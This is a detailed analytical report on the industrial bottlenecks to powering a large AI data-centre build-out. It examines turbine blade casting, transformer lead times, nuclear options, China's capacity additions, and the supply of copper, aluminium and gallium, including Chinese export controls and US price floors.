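Gas turbine factories can't just work faster, because they depend on a small number of suppliers for the hottest parts. Gas enters the turbine at around 1,500°C or more, which is hot enough to melt the metal blades, so air flows through narrow channels inside them and a ceramic coating insulates the outside. The blades that face the harshest conditions are also made from a single crystal of nickel alloy, because ordinary metal consists of many small crystals and, under heat and strain, slowly stretches and cracks where they meet.

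To make a single-crystal blade, a foundry moulds a wax copy around a ceramic core in the shape of the cooling channels. It dips the wax in ceramic slurry to build up a shell, then melts the wax out and pours in molten alloy under vacuum. The foundry draws the mould slowly out of the furnace so that the metal solidifies from one end. A narrow spiral at that end lets only one crystal through, and that crystal grows to fill the mould. If the mould comes out too fast, extra crystals form and the blade has to be scrapped. Finally, the foundry dissolves the core, drills fine holes, inspects the blade with X-rays and coats it.

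Only a few foundries can cast these turbine parts, according to Penn State. Instrumental's *Turbine Manufacturing is a Limiting Factor in the AI Datacenter Build Out* reports that turbine makers rely mainly on two companies for many of them, Howmet and Precision Castparts, which also supply jet engine makers. Siemens Energy staff told Instrumental that large castings and forgings, including blades and rotors, were still the tightest bottleneck. A rotor starts as one or more huge pieces of steel that very few presses can forge.

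A new supplier of turbine blades could take years to qualify, because a failed blade can wreck the whole turbine. Utility Dive warns that adding suppliers too quickly could shorten the life of components. A government in a hurry could accept that risk, but a fault in one supplier's blades could then shut down dozens of plants at once.

### What the turbine makers are adding

The three main makers are all expanding:

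| Maker | On order, mid-2026 | Current output | Announced expansion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GE Vernova | 116 GW | 20 GW a year | 24 GW in 2028, 30 GW in 2030 |
| Siemens Energy | 69 GW | 15–16 GW a year | Capacity for 15 more medium-sized turbines |
| Mitsubishi | 35 GW (large turbines only) | – | Double its 2024 capacity |

Demand has grown since. GE Vernova expects to have at least 130 GW under contract by the end of 2026, according to ServerNews' *Портфолио заказаов GE Vernova достигло $197 млрд* (2026). Penrod (2026) reports in *Elevated demand for gas turbines could persist through 2035* that Siemens Energy's backlog for all its products reached €164 billion by the end of September, and that its executives think high demand for turbines could last until 2035.

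GE Vernova is expanding mostly inside its existing factories. It had installed about 325 new machines by the middle of 2026 and expected to reach 400 by the end of the year. Even so, it will take four years to increase output by half. Mitsubishi planned to double its output in about the same time, from 2024 to 2028, according to Electrical Contractor. Two to four years therefore seems a fair estimate for adding a substantial production line at a company that already makes turbines.

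S&P Global estimates that announced plans across the industry would raise annual capacity by about 30% by 2030. That would bring it to only about 85 GW, while Siemens Energy has raised its forecast of the world market from 90–100 GW a year to 110–120 GW, according to S&P Global.

To supply the test case without taking turbines from other buyers, a mobilisation would have to expand production much faster than these plans do. If world manufacturing capacity rises steadily from 65 GW a year in 2026 to 85 GW a year in 2030, factories will make about 310 GW of turbines from 2027 to 2030. If a government completed the whole expansion by 2028 and capacity then stayed level, the total would be about 330 GW. The extra 20 GW would cover only about a quarter of the 76 GW needed. If capacity instead doubled to 130 GW a year by 2030, the total would be about 420 GW, and the extra 110 GW would be more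 than enough.

Doubling turbine output in four years means growth of 19% a year, compared with about 7% under present plans. The 19% rate is well below the 70% a year that American and European makers of artillery shells managed after Russia invaded Ukraine. It looks achievable for the turbine factories, but the foundries would have to double their output at the same time, and it is doubtful that they could.

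The makers have good reason to be cautious. American orders in 2025 were the highest since 2000, during a boom that soon collapsed. Turbomachinery International notes that the industry spent much of the past decade managing overcapacity. The industry also lost experienced people as it shrank, and *Myth* (2025), another Turbomachinery International article, lists that loss among the obstacles to expanding now. An analyst quoted by Jaffe said that GE Vernova's plan to reach 30 GW would depend on firming up future orders.

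High prices are attracting competitors, though. ServerNews has reported that the South Korean manufacturer Doosan Enerbility overtook Siemens Energy in the number of gas turbines ordered in the United States. Each new manufacturer adds assembly capacity, but it may have to buy castings from the same foundries as established ones.

### The test case in solar panels and batteries

Solar panels and batteries avoid the turbine queue. At a capacity factor of 25% (average output as a share of rated output), the test case needs 80 GW ÷ 0.25 = 320 GW of panels. Batteries lose some of the energy that passes through them, so 350 GW is more realistic. By Epoch AI's figures, that many panels would cover about 10,500 square kilometres, roughly the area of Lebanon.

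If the panels can carry the whole load for ten hours a day, batteries have to supply the other fourteen:

80 GW × 14 hours = 1,120 GWh

Adding a small margin brings that to 1,200 GWh. The standard battery block in Newkirk and colleagues' model stores 240 megawatt-hours (MWh) in 48 containers, so the test case would need 5,000 blocks, or 240,000 containers.

Spread over five years, the programme would install 70 GW of panels and 240 GWh of batteries a year. The United States installed about 40 GW of solar in 2024 and between 50 and 60 GWh of batteries in 2025. The programme alone would therefore need almost twice the panels and more than four times the batteries that the country installed for all uses in those years. World solar output should grow by about 600 TWh in 2026, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks*. The test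 case needs 700 TWh in total, slightly more than that year's growth.

Factories could supply the solar panels and batteries much more easily than the turbines. Battery makers could already make about 3,000 GWh a year in 2024, and the test case would use 8% of that. But most battery and solar factories are in China, so the United States would have to buy from the country it is racing against or build its own factories first.

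This system would still not provide firm power. It could run data centres through an ordinary night, but the panels produce less in winter than their yearly average, and each full day without sun would require another 1,900 GWh of storage, more than the entire overnight battery holds. Adding gas turbines for cloudy weeks would use far less fuel than running on gas alone, but it would require almost as many turbines, because they would have to cover the full load when there is no sun.

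Using the grid as backup for solar power may be quicker, with data centres running on their batteries when the grid is most strained. This would need grid connections and enough spare capacity in the right regions, but far fewer new turbines.

### Transformers and breakers

Every large power plant needs transformers to raise the voltage of its electricity, so that long lines can carry it with little loss. Other transformers lower the voltage again at the data centre. A gas version of the test case would have about 190 gas turbines and 95 steam turbines, and each turbine's generator would usually have its own transformer. If the data centres need about as many transformers, the total is around 600 large units.

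In 2019, American buyers received about 750 large transformers, more than 80% of them imported. The test case would need about 150 a year for four years, or a fifth of the 2019 total each year. Building power plants beside data centres could reduce the number needed, because the electricity would not have to travel as far.

A large transformer can weigh several hundred tonnes, and engineers usually design it for one site. Workers stack thousands of thin steel sheets to make the core. They wind copper conductors, wrapped in paper insulation, into coils and lower these over the core. Much of the winding is skilled handwork, since one misplaced turn or damaged strip of paper can cause a short circuit years later. The core and coils then dry for days in a vacuum oven, because water left in the paper would weaken the insulation. Workers seal them in a steel tank, fill it with oil and test the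 transformer at well above its working voltage. If it fails, they may have to take it apart and start again.

A factory needs only about three months to do all this, but buyers wait much longer. In mid-2025, Wood Mackenzie put the average wait at 128 weeks for a large transformer and 144 weeks for the kind that connects to a generator. Power Magazine's *Cracking the Power Supply Chain Code* reports that lead times for large transformers, high-voltage switchgear and transmission cables still run to several years.

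More money would shorten the wait for transformers by paying for more winding machines, ovens and test halls, though trained winders take longer to find. *Siemens' gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing* (Penrod, 2026) reports that Siemens Energy plans to expand its transformer manufacturing by 50% by 2030, about the same pace as GE Vernova's turbine plan. A standard design would also help, because factories could build transformers before anyone had chosen a site. A government ordering hundreds at once would be well placed to insist on a standard design.

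The grain-oriented electrical steel in transformer cores is another weak point. Makers roll and heat it repeatedly until its crystals line up in one direction, which reduces the energy the core wastes as its magnetism reverses 120 times a second. As of 2025, Cleveland-Cliffs was the only American company making it, at plants in Pennsylvania and Ohio. Transformer factories can import the steel or finished cores, but a trade dispute or a war could cut off those imports. An accident that stopped production at Cleveland-Cliffs would leave the country with no domestic supply.

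High-voltage circuit breakers, which cut off the current during a fault, also have multi-year backlogs, according to Newkirk and colleagues. A plant can't safely connect to the grid without them, even if its turbines arrive early.

Data-centre companies are competing for all this equipment. They ordered more than $5 billion of grid equipment from GE Vernova in the first half of 2026, more than twice the total for 2025. GE Vernova has also agreed to buy Trench, which makes high-voltage components, for a reported $9 billion. The deal would secure Trench's components for GE Vernova but would not in itself increase their production.

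Solid-state transformers, a new technology, might eventually ease the shortage inside data centres. They convert power with electronic switches and need much less steel and copper than conventional ones. GE Vernova has received an order for one rated at 6 MW. The test case would need nearly 17,000 of that size, and they wouldn't replace the giant transformers at power plants.

### Nuclear reactors

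In May 2025, President Trump set a target for at least three new test reactors to reach criticality, a self-sustaining chain reaction, by 4 July 2026. Though reaching criticality is an achievement for a young company, a reactor can do it while producing almost no heat and no electricity, so meeting the deadline was weak evidence of the ability to supply power commercially.

To sell power, a company still has to run its reactor hot for long periods, connect a turbine, obtain a commercial licence and find enough fuel. It then has to build many more reactors, because most of the test designs are small. At 10 MW each, it would take 10,000 to reach 100 GW. Newkirk and colleagues cite earlier research finding that supply chains for small reactors probably won't mature in time to meet AI's near-term demand.

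Large reactors have a proven design but have been slow and expensive to build in the United States. Workers began pouring concrete for the last two, at Vogtle in Georgia, in 2013, and the reactors started commercial operation in 2023 and 2024. They cost about $35 billion for 2.2 GW, more than four times as much per kilowatt as the gas plants at Portsmouth. A second pair should be quicker to build, but reactors ordered today are unlikely to open within the test case's five years.

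The fastest way to add nuclear power is to restart closed plants. Owners have been working to restart Palisades in Michigan, the undamaged unit at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania and Duane Arnold in Iowa. Together they would supply about 2.2 GW, and few other closed plants are in good enough condition to restart.

### How China builds so much

China added roughly 540 GW of capacity in 2025, about ten times what the United States added in 2024. Most of it was again solar and wind, so average output is a better guide than rated capacity. The capacity factors below are approximate and based on how Chinese plants have recently run:

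| Source | Added in 2025 | Capacity factor | Average output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar | 315 GW | 13% | 41 GW |
| Wind | 119 GW | 23% | 27 GW |
| Coal | 78 GW | 50% | 39 GW |
| Gas | 22 GW | 30% | 7 GW |
| Total | 534 GW | | 114 GW |

The solar figure comes from China's National Energy Administration and the coal figure from Global Energy Monitor, which tracks power plants. For wind, BalticWind.EU reports that China had 67% of the 178 GW installed worldwide. The 22.4 GW of gas was a national record and more than a third of the new gas capacity commissioned worldwide, according to GlobalSpec. The table leaves out a few gigawatts of nuclear and hydroelectric power.

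By this measure, China added more in one year than the 80 GW that the test case would use on average after five years. Its electricity use grew by about 500 TWh, or an average of 57 GW, half the total in the table. New solar and wind farms partly displaced older coal plants, which ran for fewer hours. China is therefore building spare capacity as well as meeting new demand, and it could power a great many data centres before it needed a crash programme.

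Decades of rapid growth in demand have made this possible. Chinese factories, construction crews and grid companies never went through twenty years of flat demand, which would have caused them to shrink. State-owned companies run the grid and many of the power plants, state banks lend to them at low interest rates, and officials can approve a long transmission line as part of a national plan. Local governments compete to attract factories, so China can now make far more solar panels than it can sell.

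Installations can grow very fast when factories have spare capacity. World wind installations rose by 40% in 2025, and the five largest suppliers were all Chinese. In May 2025, Chinese developers installed about 93 GW of solar to beat a change in pricing rules. That is almost the test case's headline figure, but at China's capacity factor those panels would generate only 12 GW on average.

In a mobilisation, the United States could copy some of this, such as the cheap loans and planned transmission lines, but it couldn't build the spare factory capacity in time. Gas turbines are a weak spot for China too, as its utilities are competing for them in the same world market. S&P Global ranks China third in demand for turbines, after the United States and the Middle East.

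### What more money can shorten

A government that wanted to add supply, rather than buy places in the queue, would have to pay for machines, factory space and training. Above all, it would have to remove the makers' fear of another collapse in demand. Energy Central reports a projected turbine price of $600 per kilowatt in 2027, nearly three times the 2019 price. At that price, a promise to buy all 76 GW of turbines in the test case would cover about $46 billion of equipment, roughly an eighth of the $360 billion for the power plants. The government would have to pay only if other buyers disappeared. A similar promise to Howmet, Precision Castparts and transformer makers might help even more.

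Private investors won't necessarily build enough power plants by themselves, even at high prices. Crosier, Onghai and Sircar (2026), in *AI for AI*, modelled an investor who already owns plants in a market like Texas. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company owns 10 GW and electricity sells for $60 per MWh. If another gigawatt would push the price down to $54, its revenue changes as follows:

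Before: 10,000 MW × $60 = $600,000 an hour

After: 11,000 MW × $54 = $594,000 an hour

The company would spend billions of dollars to earn less. A data-centre company building for its own use doesn't have this problem, and neither does a government.

Extra spending does little to speed up some manufacturing steps. Single-crystal turbine blades can grow only at a limited rate, the paper insulation in transformers takes days to dry, and a new foundry has to prove that its blades last. Companies can run more furnaces and ovens in parallel, but only after the equipment is built and workers are trained to use it. Javier Cavada of Mitsubishi Power told S&P Global that the bottleneck was the capacity of the whole supply chain, "not the demand or the capital." A guaranteed market could help the supply chain expand, but most of the benefit would come in the second half of a five-year programme.

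If supply starts to catch up with demand, several published figures should show it. GE Vernova shipped 3 GW of gas equipment in the second quarter of 2026, and that should rise to about 5 GW a quarter if its output reaches 20 GW a year. Its contracts should also start to shrink relative to its output. Contracts for 130 GW would equal six and a half years of production at that rate, up from less than six in the summer. Prices do not yet suggest that supply is catching up, since the company expects its average price per kilowatt to be almost 50% higher in 2026 than in 2025.

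The main indicator for transformers is the average wait, which would have to fall from around 130 weeks to well under 100 before a plant ordered in the programme's third year would reliably be finished in time. PJM's capacity auctions are an early indicator for power plants as a whole. The July 2026 auction attracted only about 525 MW of new supply for 2028–29, while PJM's forecast of demand for that year had risen by about 2 GW.

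## How fast mines and refineries can be expanded

The power plants and data centres in the 100 GW test case would need about 4 million tonnes of copper and perhaps 300 tonnes of gallium. Copper is much harder to produce quickly, because a new mine usually takes far longer than five years to develop. But the gallium supply is more vulnerable to export bans, because China makes 99% of the world's gallium and has already banned exports of it to the United States once, while most US copper imports come from Chile and Canada.

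### How much metal the test case needs

An AI training data centre contains about 39 tonnes of copper per megawatt, according to S&P Global's *Copper in the Age of AI* (2026). Servers hold only 2 to 7 tonnes of this. Most of the rest is in cooling equipment and in the cables and metal bars that distribute power. Gas plants need much less, about 1.1 tonnes per megawatt by an older International Energy Agency (IEA) estimate. With the 15% reserve of spare plants, the totals are:

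Data centres: 100,000 MW × 39 tonnes = 3.9 million tonnes

Gas plants: 115,000 MW × 1.1 tonnes ≈ 0.1 million tonnes

That is 800,000 tonnes a year for five years. The solar version would need about 1 million tonnes more in total.

The figure of 39 tonnes per megawatt may be too high. Mining companies helped to fund the study, and other estimates are mostly lower. Tom's Hardware's *Why copper markets are feeling the pinch* cites 27 tonnes for a Microsoft data centre built in Chicago in 2009, and 25 to 30 for AI sites. The bank Macquarie put the figure at 4.2, according to S&P Global (2024), partly because optical fibre is replacing copper data cables. Fibre can't explain most of that gap, since the 2026 study expects it to save 4 to 5 tonnes. About 27 tonnes seems a reasonable lower figure, which would reduce the data centres' total to 2.7 million tonnes.

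New power lines could add a lot to the copper needed. An analyst at Wood Mackenzie told Tom's Hardware that lines and substations for the world's new data centres might take up to 5 million tonnes of copper by 2030, while the research firm CRU assumes 1.1 million. S&P Global expects the world to add up to 30 GW of data centres a year until then. At that pace, the two estimates work out to 0.7 to 3.3 million tonnes per 100 GW. Generating power on site would avoid most of this copper use.

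AI companies can easily afford the copper. At the December 2025 price of $11,500 a tonne, 4 million tonnes would cost $46 billion, less than 2% of the cost of the data centres. If copper runs short, other buyers will stop buying before AI companies do.

Wood Mackenzie estimates that the world's data centres will use 0.6 to 0.9 million tonnes of aluminium a year at the peak, according to Press Portal's *Report Finds Grid Upgrades Drive Three to Four Times More Aluminium* (2026). Dividing that by 30 GW gives 20 to 30 tonnes per megawatt, or 2 to 3 million tonnes for the test case. This figure is rough because it combines two firms' forecasts and leaves out power lines.

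The amount of electrical steel has to be estimated from the transformers. If each of the 600 large units has a 100-tonne core, they need 60,000 tonnes. Data centres also need smaller transformers. S&P Global describes a 2.5 MW-class model with just over a tonne of copper, about 30% of its weight. If the core makes up another 40%, it weighs about 1.4 tonnes. If data centres need 80,000 of these transformers, including backups, their cores add about 110,000 tonnes, bringing the total to about 170,000.

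Gallium is needed in much smaller amounts. IEA's *Energy and AI* (2025) estimates that data centres could need up to 10% of today's supply, or about 90 tonnes, in 2030. The test case would build 20 GW a year, two-thirds of the 30 GW that S&P Global expects worldwide, so its share would be about 60 tonnes.

| Material | Test case, per year | US output | World output | Test case as share of world | China's share of world |
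|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | 800,000 t | 1.0 million t mined, 0.85 million t refined | 29 million t refined | 3% | 48% |
| Aluminium | 400,000–600,000 t | 660,000 t smelted | 74 million t smelted | Under 1% | 61% |
| Electrical steel for transformers | 34,000 t | One producer | About 3 million t | 1% | More than half |
| Gallium | 60 t | None | 900 t | 7% | 99% |

The copper and gallium output figures are for 2025 and come from the US Geological Survey (USGS) summaries *Copper* (Flanagan, 2026) and *Gallium* (Schnebele, 2026). The aluminium figures come from the USGS summary by Merrill (2026). The world figure for electrical steel is approximate.

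Every year the test case would need about 80% as much copper as American mines produce, and 60 to 90% as much aluminium as American smelters do. Some of this metal would reach the United States inside imported transformers and servers, so American mines and smelters wouldn't have to produce it all. The world copper market was already tight. Tom's Hardware reports that the International Copper Study Group expected a shortfall of 150,000 tonnes in 2026.

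Data centres also need germanium for optical fibre and rare earths for the magnets in hard drives and fans. Nobody seems to have published a reliable figure for how much germanium a data centre needs per megawatt. The Oregon Group, citing the IEA, puts data centres' needs in 2030 at 3% of world rare earth demand.

### What the 29-year figure counts

A mine in the United States takes almost 29 years to go from discovery to production, and only mines in Zambia take longer, according to *Mine development times* (Bonakdarpour, Hoffman and Rajan, 2024). The National Mining Association, the industry's lobby group, supported the study, which was produced by S&P Global.

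The figure is an average for 13 mines, and only three of them had opened. The researchers used the owners' planned dates for the other ten, or assumed 2030 if there was no date. The three open mines took 13 years on average, so the others must average about:

((13 × 29) − (3 × 13)) ÷ 10 ≈ 34 years

For much of that time, nobody was trying hard to build a mine. The count for the Lithium Nevada deposit starts at its discovery in 1978, decades before electric cars made lithium valuable. The count for the Pebble copper deposit in Alaska starts in 1990, and the mine may never open. The average therefore measures how long American deposits have gone undeveloped, and is a poor guide to how long a determined builder would need.

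An earlier S&P Global analysis has the opposite problem, because it covers only mines that succeeded. It found an average of 15.7 years for 127 mines around the world that had opened since 2002. For the 34 copper mines among them, the stages were:

| Stage | Average time |
|---|---|
| Discovery, exploration and studies | 12.4 years |
| Decision to build, including raising money | 1.4 years |
| Construction | 2.4 years |

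Permits are part of the first stage. In S&P Global's 2026 study, getting a US federal agency to accept a complete plan takes two to three years, and the environmental review and permit take another five to seven. Permitting therefore takes seven to ten of the 29 years, or about a quarter to a third. Construction and start-up then take three to eight years. How long permitting takes depends heavily on the rules, since Michigan approved the Eagle mine only a year after its owner finished the main engineering study. None of the three mines that opened was on federal land, where permits are harder to get and lawsuits more likely.

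Even if the government waived every remaining permit on the first day of the test case, a copper mine with completed studies would need nearly four years for financing and construction at the average pace. It would then produce for about a year before the five years ended. A newly discovered deposit would produce nothing in that time.

Money doesn't guarantee speed either. The Canadian company First Quantum bought the Cobre Panama project in 2012, 44 years after its discovery, and has invested $11 billion. Production began in 2019.

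### More copper from existing mines

American copper mine production fell from 1.23 million tonnes in 2021 to about 1 million in 2025 because ore grades declined and several ore-processing plants had shutdowns. Returning to the 2021 level would add about 230,000 tonnes a year, more than a quarter of what the test case needs, but it would take new equipment, especially where the ore has become poorer.

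Reopening the Cobre Panama mine could add even more copper. It produced about 350,000 tonnes a year at its peak, but closed in November 2023 after mass protests led up to a Supreme Court ruling in Panama that struck down its contract. It was still shut when S&P Global published its study in January 2026. American emergency laws can't reopen it, and other countries would also bid for its copper.

New mines also need engineers. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Launches $100 Million Initiative to Build America's Critical Minerals Workforce* (2026) estimates that American mining will need about 6,000 new engineers over the next decade, or 600 a year. US universities awarded only 327 degrees in mining and mineral engineering in 2020. The department wants to double the number of graduates in mining-related subjects within two years. Doubling would roughly close the gap, but most students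 who start a four-year degree now will graduate in 2030 or later.

Copper ore needs several stages of processing after it is dug up. It is usually less than 1% copper, so the mine crushes it, mixes it with water and chemicals, and skims off a powder, called concentrate, that is about a quarter copper. A smelter melts the concentrate into metal that is about 99% pure. A refinery then passes an electric current through the metal to make it pure enough for wire.

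The United States has only two copper smelters that process ore, and in 2025 it exported concentrate containing 340,000 tonnes of copper. Another smelter could keep some of that copper in the country. But Chinese companies have built so much smelting capacity that the fees smelters earn for treating concentrate have collapsed, so a private American smelter would struggle to make money. The test case doesn't strictly need a new smelter as long as Chile and other friendly countries keep selling refined copper. China already buys twice as much of Chile's refined copper as the United States does, so the two would compete for it in a shortage, and some of the extra copper for American data centres would be copper that Chinese factories would otherwise have used.

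### Aluminium and the price of electricity

The United States could expand aluminium production faster than copper mining. Its smelters can make 1.31 million tonnes a year but produced about half of that in 2025, and the idle capacity would be enough for the test case. In August 2025, the owner of a South Carolina smelter announced plans to restart 50,000 tonnes of yearly capacity by mid-2026, less than a year later.

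A modern smelter uses about 14.5 MWh of electricity per tonne, so restarting all the idle capacity would take about 1.1 GW. That is about 1% of the test case, but it would be hard for smelters to outbid data centres for it. At the 2025 American price, aluminium was worth about $4,000 a tonne:

Aluminium smelter: $4,000 ÷ 14.5 MWh ≈ $275 of sales per MWh

AI cloud, at $10–12 billion a year per gigawatt: $1,140–1,370 of sales per MWh

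An AI company earns four to five times as much from the same electricity as a smelter does. Without cheap power or some other support, owners of idle smelters have a strong reason to sell their grid connections instead of restarting.

### Gallium and germanium as by-products

Alumina refineries can recover gallium from bauxite, so producing more of it doesn't require gallium mines. Bauxite, the main ore of aluminium, contains about 50 grams of gallium per tonne. Refineries dissolve bauxite in hot caustic soda, and some of the gallium dissolves with the alumina. They reuse the liquid many times, so gallium builds up in it. To recover the metal, a refinery pumps some of the liquid through a resin that captures gallium, washes the gallium out of the resin, and separates it from the solution with an electric current.

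Adding this equipment to a working refinery might take two or three years, and the owner already has the site, the ore and most of the permits. In October 2025, the United States agreed to invest in a plant of this kind in Western Australia. The plant is designed to produce 100 tonnes a year, more than the test case would use.

The raw material for gallium is plentiful. The world mines roughly 450 million tonnes of bauxite a year, which contains about 22,000 tonnes of gallium, and refineries recover about 4% of it. Few companies outside China recover gallium, mainly because of its price. Chinese producers can make 1,600 tonnes a year but made only 900 in 2025, so they could easily flood the market. Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan stopped production between 2013 and 2016. About 100 tonnes of idle capacity remains in these countries, South Korea and Ukraine, although some of it may be unusable.

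Producers of by-product metals respond mostly to the price of the main metal. A zinc mine in Tennessee that also supplied germanium closed in November 2023. The price of germanium then nearly tripled, from about $1,400 a kilogram in 2023 to $4,100 in 2025, but the mine stayed shut (Tolcin, 2026, *Germanium*). Germanium is too small a part of the mine's income to make up for a bad zinc market, so a government that wants more germanium may have to subsidise zinc.

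### China's export controls

China has imposed four main sets of controls since 2023 that affect materials for AI and power equipment:

| Began | What China controls | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Gallium and germanium exports need licences | In force |
| December 2024 | Ban on exporting gallium, germanium, antimony and very hard materials to the United States, and stricter checks on graphite | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
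| April 2025 | Seven rare earths, including yttrium, need licences | In force |
| October 2025 | Five more rare earths, some processing and battery technology, and foreign products containing Chinese rare earths | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |

China suspended the last of these for a year in November 2025, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi in South Korea. It has now extended the suspension by only two months, while the two governments negotiate a longer trade deal, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). It also extended its suspension of the ban on gallium and germanium by two months, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). Sales to American military users remain banned. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) notes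 that the truce never covered the April 2025 licences.

The gallium ban did less harm than many people expected. American manufacturers used 19 tonnes in 2025, about the same as before, and imports of the metal more than doubled to 25 tonnes. The gallium presumably came through other countries or from existing stocks abroad. However, the average import price rose by about 30%, and American users held only about two months' supply at the end of the year.

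Germanium was scarcer. US imports of the metal fell by two-thirds in 2025, and China's exports to all countries in the first nine months of the year were a fifth of their level in the same months of 2023. With so little leaving China, buyers had less to gain from getting Chinese germanium through another country.

Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis told Reuters, according to Longport, that American chipmakers' stocks of scandium, another of the seven rare earths, would last months rather than years. He was mainly concerned about 5G chips for phones and networks, and it isn't clear that the controls have delayed any AI chips.

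### Yttrium in gas turbines

The ceramic coating that protects turbine blades is less than a millimetre thick. It is mostly zirconia, with about 7% yttrium oxide to stop it from cracking as it heats and cools. Even at 100 kg of yttrium per turbine, which is probably a large overestimate, the test case's 190 turbines would need only 19 tonnes. The world produces at least several hundred times that amount each year.

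China's exports of yttrium to the United States slowed in early 2025 and then stopped. Prices outside China rose 4,400% between January and November, according to Kearney and Jackson in *GE Vernova working with US government to boost stocks of yttrium*. Some companies that coat jet engine parts had to limit production.

The turbine makers coped better. Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi told Reuters that their gas turbine businesses had seen no direct effect (Jackson, Lampert and colleagues). GE Vernova had enough yttrium to last into 2026 and was working with the government to get more. It shipped 3 GW of gas equipment in the second quarter of 2026, so a lack of yttrium evidently hadn't stopped production.

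That is good evidence that the shortage was manageable, but the companies were partly relying on stockpiles. If those run out, a shortfall of a few tonnes of yttrium could delay billions of dollars' worth of turbines. Air Freight News (2025) reports that GE Vernova is investing in alternatives, but a new coating would need long testing before companies would use it in turbines.

### How a price floor works

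The best-known American response is the July 2025 agreement with MP Materials, which owns the Mountain Pass rare earth mine in California. The Defense Department bought $400 million of the company's shares and guaranteed it at least $110 a kilogram for ten years for neodymium and praseodymium, the main rare earths in strong magnets. The market price was then about $60.

The guarantee protects the company if Chinese producers cut their prices. For each kilogram:

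| Market price | Buyer pays | Government adds | MP Materials receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60 | $60 | $50 | $110 |
| $90 | $90 | $20 | $110 |
| $130 | $130 | Nothing | $130 |

Once MP Materials' new magnet factory is running, the government will also take 30% of anything above $110, which is $6 in the last row. If the company produced 2,000 tonnes in a year when the market price was $60, the floor would cost the government $100 million.

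A price floor makes a bank's loan to a new plant much safer, because China might otherwise push the price down just as the plant opens. But the government takes on an open-ended bill, and a company with a guaranteed price has less reason to cut its costs.

A price floor for gallium would be cheap. If the government guaranteed $1,000 a kilogram and the market price fell to $300, supporting 60 tonnes a year would cost $42 million, about as much as the test case spends on power plants in five hours. A floor for copper on the scale the test case needs, 800,000 tonnes a year, would cost far more: $800 million a year for each $1,000 a tonne that the market price fell below the floor. S&P Global calculates that about 40% of planned copper projects would have been unprofitable at the average 2025 price of $9,500 a tonne, so some of them might need that support if prices fell back.

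### What American money has produced

MP Materials made about 1,300 tonnes of separated neodymium and praseodymium in 2024 and nearly 1,900 tonnes in the first nine months of 2025, but it had installed most of the equipment before the agreement. The increase also does little for the test case, because Mountain Pass ore contains hardly any yttrium and data centres could probably manage with fewer rare earth magnets if they had to.

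Project Vault, which President Trump launched in February 2026, is a stockpile of critical minerals for manufacturers. It has about $12 billion, of which $10 billion is a loan from the government's Export-Import Bank. The full amount would buy about 1 million tonnes of copper, a quarter of what the test case needs. Five years' worth of gallium for the test case would cost only about $175 million at 2025 prices, although such a large order would push the price up.

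President Trump says his administration's investments in metals and minerals have reached $40 billion, according to Industrial Info Resources' *Trump Touts Investments in Private Mining Companies*. That total covers many kinds of project and doesn't show how much of the money companies have received or spent. One round in August 2026 was worth $500 million.

Output has yet to rise much. In 2025, American mines produced 5% less copper than in 2024, smelters produced slightly less aluminium, and nobody in the country produced primary gallium or refined germanium from ore. Most of the money came later, so this doesn't prove that it was wasted. If First Quantum's costs in Panama are a guide, $40 billion could build three or four large copper mines that together produce well over 1 million tonnes a year, but they would produce hardly any copper within the first five years of the effort.

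Small awards for by-product metals may produce results sooner. In November 2025, the Department of War (formerly the Defense Department) granted $29.9 million for a demonstration plant in Louisiana to recover gallium and scandium from industrial waste. The market for these metals is so small that even a modest commercial successor could add noticeably to supply, though the demonstration plant itself won't operate at full scale.

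### Using less copper, recycling and stockpiling

The quickest way to get more copper may be to design data centres that need less of it. Cables have to be thick enough for the current they carry, so a higher voltage allows thinner ones. Nvidia wants to supply server racks with 800-volt DC in place of the usual 415-volt AC. For a rack that draws 1 MW:

AC at 415 volts: 3 conductors × 1,390 amps = 4,170 amps

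DC at 800 volts: 2 conductors × 1,250 amps = 2,500 amps

The DC version needs about 40% less conductor. Adio (2026), writing for CRU, cites an industry estimate that it could reduce total copper requirements by around 45%. A 45% reduction across the whole data centre would save almost 1.8 million tonnes in the test case, close to two years of American mine output. The real saving would be smaller, since cooling systems need copper whatever the voltage.

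Data centres can also use aluminium cables. These need about 1.6 times the cross-section of copper cables, which makes them awkward in crowded server halls, but they weigh half as much and work well for many outdoor connections. Replacing copper data cables with optical fibre would save another 0.4 to 0.5 million tonnes. But fibre needs germanium, which comes mostly from China, while copper can be bought from Chile.

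Home concludes in *AI may not be the demand booster copper bulls expect* that gallium and germanium are more likely than copper to hold up data centres. That seems right for the next year or two, when a new Chinese ban could take effect overnight. Over five years, copper is the bigger problem, because a few new recovery plants could replace Chinese gallium, but there is no comparably quick way to add hundreds of thousands of tonnes of copper.

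Recycling could help most with aluminium. The United States exported 2.2 million tonnes of aluminium scrap in 2025 and imported 0.9 million. The difference is more than twice the test case's yearly need. Recyclers can't easily turn mixed scrap into electrical cable, but about 80% of the aluminium inside a data centre goes into cooling systems, racks and enclosures, which have less strict metal requirements. Melting scrap also takes about a twentieth of the energy needed to make new metal.

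There is less to gain from copper scrap. American companies recovered about 920,000 tonnes of copper from scrap in 2025, but 760,000 tonnes of that came from factory offcuts, which return metal to manufacturers without adding to the total supply. The other 160,000 tonnes came from discarded products. Collecting more of them would increase supply, and new plants can open fairly quickly. A smelter for recycled copper in Georgia started production in 2025, about three years after construction began.

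The United States has also built up a copper stockpile by accident. Traders rushed to import refined copper in 2025 because they expected tariffs, and stocks rose from 123,000 tonnes to 450,000. That would supply the test case for almost seven months. But the government doesn't own any of it, and would have to buy or seize the metal to use it.

Stockpiling makes most sense for gallium, germanium and yttrium, because a few truckloads would cover years of use. The best time to buy gallium and germanium is while China's ban is suspended. Yttrium is harder to obtain because exporters still need a licence for each sale, but manufacturers outside China hold some, and recyclers could recover more from production waste.

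### Output figures that would settle the dispute

Metal output from new plants would be better evidence than funding announcements. For copper, the most useful figure is American mine output. A rise from 1 million tonnes to more than 1.2 million by 2028 would show that existing mines can recover quickly, whereas continued decline would support the sceptics. Exports of concentrate are also useful to track, because a fall while mine output held steady would mean American smelters were processing more of the country's own ore.

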